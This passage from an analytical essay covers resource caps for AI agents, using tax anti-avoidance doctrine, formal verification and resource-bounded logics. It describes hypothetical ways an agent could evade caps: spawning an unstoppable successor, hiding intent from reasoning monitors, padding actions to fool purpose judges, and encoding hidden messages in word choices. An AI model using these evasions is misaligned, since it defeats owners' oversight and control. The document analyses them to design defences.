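The legal scholar David Weisbach gave an economic defence of standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A simple rule treats common transactions correctly and some rare ones badly, but the rare ones become common as taxpayers discover the mistake and seek them out. Lawmakers then have to add exceptions, which contain mistakes of their own. An anti-abuse standard that supplements the rules lets them stay simple. His *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002) assesses such doctrines by their effect on the cost of raising revenue rather than by whether avoidance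 is wrong.

Weisbach's point about rare cases applies even more to an agent, which can use the best loophole it finds every month.

How much a standard deters depends on the penalty and on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a scheme saves S in tax, and q is the probability that the authorities both notice the scheme and defeat it. If they do, the taxpayer pays S after all, plus a 40 per cent penalty. Ignoring fees and interest, the expected gain is

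(1 − q)S − 0.4qS = S(1 − 1.4q)

which is positive whenever q is below about 71 per cent. At the 20 per cent rate, q would have to exceed 83 per cent to make the scheme a loss. With no penalty, a scheme with any chance of success is worth trying. An owner who only charges A for the hidden hours when somebody finds them is in that last position.

Critics say that standards make the law less certain. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that detailed rules let both taxpayers and the government work out the tax due with reasonable accuracy. Judges disagree even on when section 7701(o) applies. In 2025 the Tax Court held that a judge must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test. In Liberty Global's case, the Tenth Circuit majority called that issue a "red herring" because the company had sought a benefit that Congress didn't intend.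 An industry group counted four competing standards for relevance, according to Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*.

In August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit voted nine to three not to rehear *Liberty Global v. United States*. Judge Allison Eid dissented, objecting that the majority's approach leaves too much to courts and the government. The tax authority is also testing how far the doctrine reaches. Preng and colleagues report that it has sought the 40 per cent penalty in a case about a method of reporting sales that the code applies by default.

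The result can also depend on how a judge draws the boundaries of a transaction, as Rosenberg (2019) argues in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that Eid, in her original dissent, looked at Liberty Global's steps one at a time. Viewed that way, the first three were basic business transactions and the fourth was a real sale, so the doctrine didn't apply. The majority looked at the plan as a whole. Route 1 would also pass if judged one step at a time, because starting a small program is harmless and so is a program that translates old documents.

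Uncertainty is less of a problem for an agent than for a company if the agent can ask. Liberty Global had to commit billions of dollars before any court ruled, but A can describe its plan to the owner and wait an hour for the answer. Uncertainty becomes a problem again if A has to ask about every purchase, so the owner still needs clear rules for ordinary cases, such as buying a 30-dollar dictionary.

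### Searching for loopholes before anyone uses them

Liberty Global found its loophole with the help of tax professionals in the United States and Europe, and the plan went through sixteen versions. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposes that governments use an AI system to find tax-minimisation strategies first. Officials would run a proposed law through the system and repair any loophole it found before the law took effect.

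This was only a proposal. In 2023 the same three researchers found that GPT-3, then a leading language model, made many mistakes even on simple statutes they had invented for the test. That result is weak evidence about current models, which reason far better. A system that could do the job would be just as useful to a tax adviser, so the government would have to search at least as well as the people it taxes.

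An owner could test a resource cap in the same way. The owner would give a search system the wording of the cap, the ledger's rules and a description of what A can do, and ask it for a plan π that maximises

gap(π) = X(π) − charge(π)

where X is everything that anyone spends on A's goal and the charge is what the ledger would record. Under the simple cap, route 1 has a gap of 900 compute-hours. The owner could then add an attribution rule and search again. The persuasion route would show up only if the description included people who read A's letters.

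Unlike a tax authority, the owner can search for loopholes before A starts and change the cap without a vote in Congress. But a search that finds no loopholes may have missed some, and A may be better at finding them than the system that tested the cap. Standards remain useful for the loopholes that the search misses.

### What would an agent learn from a judge of purpose?

Tax judges infer purpose largely from documents. Liberty Global and its advisers had called the loophole a "last day of year rule/mismatch" and given the plan a code name, Project Soy. The trial judge concluded that "the direct and circumstantial evidence" showed only a tax-avoiding purpose, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026). Few advisers will be so frank again. Preng and colleagues sensibly recommend that taxpayers document a genuine non-tax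 purpose at the time of the transaction, though dishonest taxpayers can also create such a record.

An owner could have a person or another AI system judge A's purpose from A's written reasoning. This may work well as long as nobody trains A on the verdicts. If developers penalise A whenever the judge objects, training favours any plan that gets past the judge, including one that only looks harmless. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in a model that cheated on programming tasks. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. Such training lowers q in the deterrence formula.

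Judging A by its actions, as the Supreme Court judged Gregory, is more robust. The judge would look at what the successor ran, how long it ran and where the pages went, and would ignore A's explanation. A could still learn to alter the facts a little. If the judge objects to programs that only translate the archive, A can have its successor spend nine of its 900 hours indexing letters for a museum.

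Liberty Global tried something similar when it argued that its steps helped it comply with Belgian company law. According to Tax Controversy 360's *Section 7701(o)*, the trial judge answered that an action can further an end without having that end as a substantial purpose. A ledger can be more exact than a court here, because it can charge A for the 891 hours spent on the archive and leave out the nine that went to the museum.

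The owner could also tie penalties to disclosure, as the law does. If A reports an unusual arrangement before starting it, the owner charges the outside hours at the ordinary rate. If A doesn't report it, the owner charges a higher rate. This gives A a reason to disclose doubtful plans, but only if the owner finds enough of the unreported ones. To find them, the owner needs some checks whose results are never used in A's training. For example, a human investigator could reconstruct a random sample of A's jobs from the computing suppliers' records.

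## Can a limit that counts indirect resources be formally checked?

An owner who has decided which outside resources to charge to an agent still has to put the decision in a form that a verifier can check against a world model. Five specifications cover most of the rules an owner might choose:

1. **Own-use cap.** c_A ≤ B. What A itself uses stays within its budget.
2. **Ledger cap.** Σ_i u_i ≤ B, where i runs over A and every helper that has received part of A's budget, and u_i is what each one uses.
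3. **Counterfactual cap.** E[X | π] − E[X | π_0] ≤ B, where X is everything that anyone spends on A's goal, π is A's policy and π_0 is a policy of doing nothing.
4. **Control cap.** c_A + Σ_j x_j ≤ B, where j runs over everyone and everything that A can command, and x_j is what each spends on A's goal.
5. **Purpose standard.** J(r, p) = allowed, where r is the record of what A did, p is the purpose that the owner wrote down, and J is a judge's verdict.

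To compare them, suppose the owner wants to limit all the work that goes into the archive. The owner has separate budgets for compute, money and human work (50 hours), and a ledger that covers the owner's machines and accounts but no outside computers. A charge is wrong if A didn't bring in the resource or has already been charged for it.

| Route | Own-use cap | Ledger cap | Counterfactual cap | Control cap | Purpose standard |
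|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building (900 outside compute-hours) | Missed | Missed, unless the successor runs on budget that A handed down | Caught | Caught while A can command the successor | Probably caught |
| 2. Outsourcing (400 compute-hours that the operator bears) | Missed | Missed | Caught, if somebody can estimate the hours | Missed | Could go either way |
| 3. Borrowing (5,000 dollars) | Missed | Caught, but wrongly charged again on repayment unless the owner exempts repayments | Caught | Caught, unless the lender pays the supplier directly | Could go either way |
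| 4. Hiring (40 hours) | Missed | Missed, unless the ledger has an account for human hours | Caught, but wrongly charged if the owner also converts the hours into money | Missed, because the translators can refuse | Rightly allowed |
| 5. Persuading (300 hours, 240 of them due to A's letter) | Missed | Missed | Caught, but wrongly charged for people who never help if the verifier assumes the worst | Missed | Could go either way |

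### What could a verifier prove?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10. The lower levels rely on testing. At level 9, the verifier establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. A proof that failure can't happen is a special case of this. At level 10, people can also read and check the proof themselves.

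The own-use cap could reach level 9. Its world model needs to cover only A's processes and accounts, the meter that measures them and the switch that stops A. If the meter deducts the most each step could use before the step runs, a verifier could prove that A never exceeds its budget. The proof would be correct even if A used all five routes.

For the ledger cap, the world model also has to include the helpers, the gateway, the passwords, and messages that arrive late or twice, but not what any person wants. Conservation proofs already show that recorded use stays within the budget, but they don't rule out a payment by A that nobody recorded. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* distinguishes this from a stronger claim, effect conservation, which requires that every real payment match exactly one operation in the ledger, and that settled charges plus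 the maximum cost of anything still uncertain stay within the budget.

The proof of effect conservation assumes that six parts of the system can be trusted, including the gateway and the authority that certifies outcomes. It also concerns an abstract design, so the builders of a real system have to show separately that theirs behaves the same way. The owner can test the gateway's security but has to judge whether A can get around it. The arithmetic is easier to verify, because the static check that Talluri and colleagues describe takes time proportional to the number of agents and links, and owners can combine groups of agents that have passed it without checking each group again.

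The counterfactual cap handles volunteers best, but it needs by far the most difficult model. The model has to describe how lenders, operators and volunteers respond to A, and what they would have done without it. If M is the set of all the ways they might behave, the verifier has to show for every m in M that

E_m[X | π] − E_m[X | π_0] ≤ B

Suppose A writes to people and asks each for 30 hours of work. As before, 10 per cent agree, and 2 per cent would have volunteered anyway, so each letter brings in 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 extra hours on average. With a budget of 50 human hours, the number of letters A may send depends on the guarantee the owner wants:

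- **The extra help can never exceed 50 hours:** one letter, because two people might both agree and work 60 hours.
- **The chance of exceeding 50 hours is at most 5 per cent:** four letters, if people decide independently. The chance is then about 3.4 per cent.
- **The average stays within 50 hours:** 20 letters, which bring in 48 extra hours on average but exceed the budget almost half the time.

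The one-letter limit is the only one that doesn't depend on the estimated response rate. If letters are twice as persuasive as the owner thinks, four of them exceed the budget about 12 per cent of the time. Even the one-letter limit assumes that the recipient doesn't pass the letter on. If M includes a recipient who founds a translation society, the worst case may have no upper limit, and the verifier has to reject every letter.

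Checking the control cap requires a map of passwords, contracts and channels of command. For machines, a verifier could search the map and prove that no chain of passwords leads from A to an unlisted computer. For people, the verifier can only estimate whether someone would obey A, for example when an operator gets most of its income from A.

A verifier can't prove that a judge's verdict matches the owner's purpose, because nobody has formally specified that purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues place evaluation by human judges at level 1 of their scale of specifications, and ordinary-language rules interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2. A verifier could still prove facts about the procedure, for example that every job above 100 compute-hours reached the judge before it started.

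The owner can also test the judge. If the judge decides 300 randomly chosen test cases correctly, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1 per cent. But A has a reason to look for plans unlike the test cases.

### A logic for what a group can do within a budget

The logic that earlier showed why the loan escapes a cap, RB±ATL, is a formal language for questions of this kind. It adds budgets to alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), and a simpler relative, RB-ATL, leaves out actions that produce resources. A typical formula in either is

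⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩ φ U ψ

which means that group A has a strategy, at a cost of at most b, that keeps φ true until ψ becomes true. One example in Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics*, concerns two agents that need at most 100 units of energy to reach a position where one of them can stay in orbit for ever without using more. On the way there, they can abort at any time at no extra cost.

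A model checker is a program that takes a finite model and a formula and works out whether the formula is true. The difficulty depends heavily on whether agents can gain resources as well as use them:

- When actions only consume resources, the algorithm that Alechina and colleagues described in 2015 takes time proportional to m × |φ|^r, where m is the number of transitions in the model, |φ| is the length of the formula and r is the number of resources. (The length grows with the size of the budget, so counting in seconds instead of hours makes the check much slower.)
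- When actions can also produce resources, the 2018 paper shows that the worst-case time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^n, where n is the size of the problem. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion steps, and for n = 6 about 18 billion billion. If the number of resources is fixed, a single exponential is enough.
- *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) proves that a variant with prices takes exponential time in the worst case.
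- For one close relative of RB±ATL, no algorithm can answer every question. The main difference is that agents in RB±ATL can always do nothing at no cost.

Checking becomes easier again if every action uses up some of one resource, such as time. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simpler algorithms for this case, including one for the whole of a logic that has no general algorithm without this condition. Budgets that only go down are both easier to check and harder to evade, so an owner has good reason not to let a system add to its budget by borrowing or earning.

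Producing resources can remove the need for a starting budget. The agent in the earlier example needs 3 units of a resource on its own. With a partner, it can repeat a cycle of actions that leaves the pair with more of the resource each time, so they can start with none, even though the logic counts everything they both use.

The logic could help an owner find loopholes. *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL* (Alechina, Demri and Logan) gives an algorithm that calculates how much of a resource a goal requires, instead of testing one fixed budget. Translating the archive takes 1,000 compute-hours. If A can do it with 100 of its own hours in a model that includes outside computers, the other 900 must come from computers the cap doesn't count.

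This search would miss the volunteers, because the logic only counts what A can achieve no matter what they do, and they can refuse. To include them, the owner would have to put them in the same group as A and check what they could all achieve together.

The logic can also define what it means for A to command another party j. A must be able to make sure that j works at some point, and also be able to make sure that j never works:

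⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F work_j and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬work_j

where F means "at some time" and G means "always". The answer depends on when the owner asks. Once A has released a successor with no off switch, it can't prevent the successor from working, so the control cap misses it. Before the launch, A could still choose either outcome. An owner who applies the test at the start of the month would therefore count the successor's 900 hours, even if nobody can stop it later.

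These formulas describe what A can do within a budget, but to verify a cap, the owner needs to know that the total can never exceed B, whatever A and everyone else do. If A has a strategy that uses 100 hours, it may also have one that uses 1,000. ATL can express the cap too, but the model has to list all the possible helpers in advance. If there are 30 and each can either work or stay idle, every state has more than a billion combinations of actions to check.

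### Do proofs reach the physical and social world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, while the main threats from AI involve the physical world and people. For example, engineers used a verification tool on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the software wouldn't make it fail, but this didn't guarantee the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

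A proof of the ledger cap has the same limitation. It may show that the ledger's software is correct, but not that the machine in the owner's building matches the one in the proof. Dickson expects that checking such claims will require intensive, continuous inspection.

Another of his objections applies directly to persuasion. People who model a chatbot can't know what a reader will do with its answer, which might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger. A commenter on his post makes a similar point about software. Engineers can prove that a program does what they want, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server, they would need a model of every server it might reach.

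Some people who favor formal methods share part of this view. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm is bound to be incomplete, and develops the idea of physical limits that don't depend on software. A simple example would be a fuse that limits the electricity to A's computers, but like c_A, it limits only the machines connected to it.

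Defenders reply that they are claiming less than the critics assume. One reader of Dickson's post pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed much narrower guarantees, such as AI hardware with a time limit or a remote off switch. Omohundro answered that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He wrote that provable hardware could let people put hard controls on an AI's compute and its ability to replicate.

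Such hardware would close route 1 only if the outside computers had it too. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge" and said his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. An owner with one data centre can't arrange that.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply, which is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least

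(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, this is 99 per cent if ε is one in 100,000, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000. The formula is useful for machines, whose failure rates engineers can measure. Nobody has the data to justify an ε of one in 100,000 for people's reactions to a new kind of letter. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a system may need weaker models for its social surroundings than for its sensors.

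They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument doesn't work well for persuasion. Sending a letter uses almost none of A's resources, so A can send many that will probably fail, while the owner has to limit the rare one that succeeds. A can benefit from a response that neither A nor the owner could have predicted.

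Their best defence is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit, so the owner can ask which are safe to rely on. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* observes that such guarantees usually come down to enforcing some boundary, and asks whether anyone can enforce it without assuming what the guarantee was meant to show. An owner can enforce the ledger cap without that assumption, because unplugging a network cable or cancelling a password doesn't require predicting what A will do. For the counterfactual cap, the boundary is the set M of human behaviours, and the owner would already have to know how people respond to A to draw it correctly.

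### Closing the channels instead

An owner who can't limit the effect of A's letters can stop A from sending any, and can also take away its payments and outside accounts. If every channel is closed, the own-use cap is then enough, as with the restricted outputs considered earlier. Ye and Tan's contracts can close channels this way. For example, they can prevent an agent hired to analyse data from using a payment service, even if one is technically within reach.

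In the archive example, closing the channels prevents little permitted work. A's 100 compute-hours produce 1,000 pages a month. Its 1,000 dollars would pay for about 67 hours of human translation, or 133 more pages, so a ban on payments reduces the total by about 12 per cent. Other agents would lose much more. A purchasing agent that can't pay is useless, and so is a customer-service agent that can't send messages.

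Human approval for each transfer keeps the channels open but takes people's time. Suppose A asks for permission to make 200 payments, messages and program launches a month. At three minutes each, the reviews take ten hours. If the reviewer has to find out what each program would run, and each review takes 20 minutes as a result, the total is about 67 hours, more than the 40 hours of work that A hired.

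Talluri and colleagues reduce the load on reviewers by sorting tools into four levels of risk, from reading data to running programs, and making human approval depend on the level. An owner who required approval only for running programs would still let A write to volunteers freely. Approval also gives A a new person to persuade, since the reviewer has to read its requests.

A still has to deliver its answer even when every other channel is closed. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds proven facts to a library. This is nearly a closed system because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, and nobody has to trust the AI's explanation of it.

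A translation, however, needs human readers. The owner can delete a translator's note that asks for help, but a hidden message is harder to remove. Suppose A can choose between two equally good words at 50 places on each page. Each choice carries one bit, so 1,000 pages carry 50,000 bits, enough for about 6,000 characters of plain text. If a copy of A later read the pages and knew the code, it could recover a plan or a short program. The owner could have another system reword every page, which would scramble the message but use more compute and make the translation less exact.

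A's answer may also be a program. If the owner asks A for a translation tool and runs it for 900 hours on other machines, the owner has helped A get its successor. For cases like this, Omohundro recommends that an untrusted AI supply a proof along with its design, and that a trusted system check the proof before anyone uses the design. The tool could come with a proof that it stops after 50 compute-hours and never opens a network connection. The owner could then enter those 50 hours in the ledger before starting the tool, as with any other helper.
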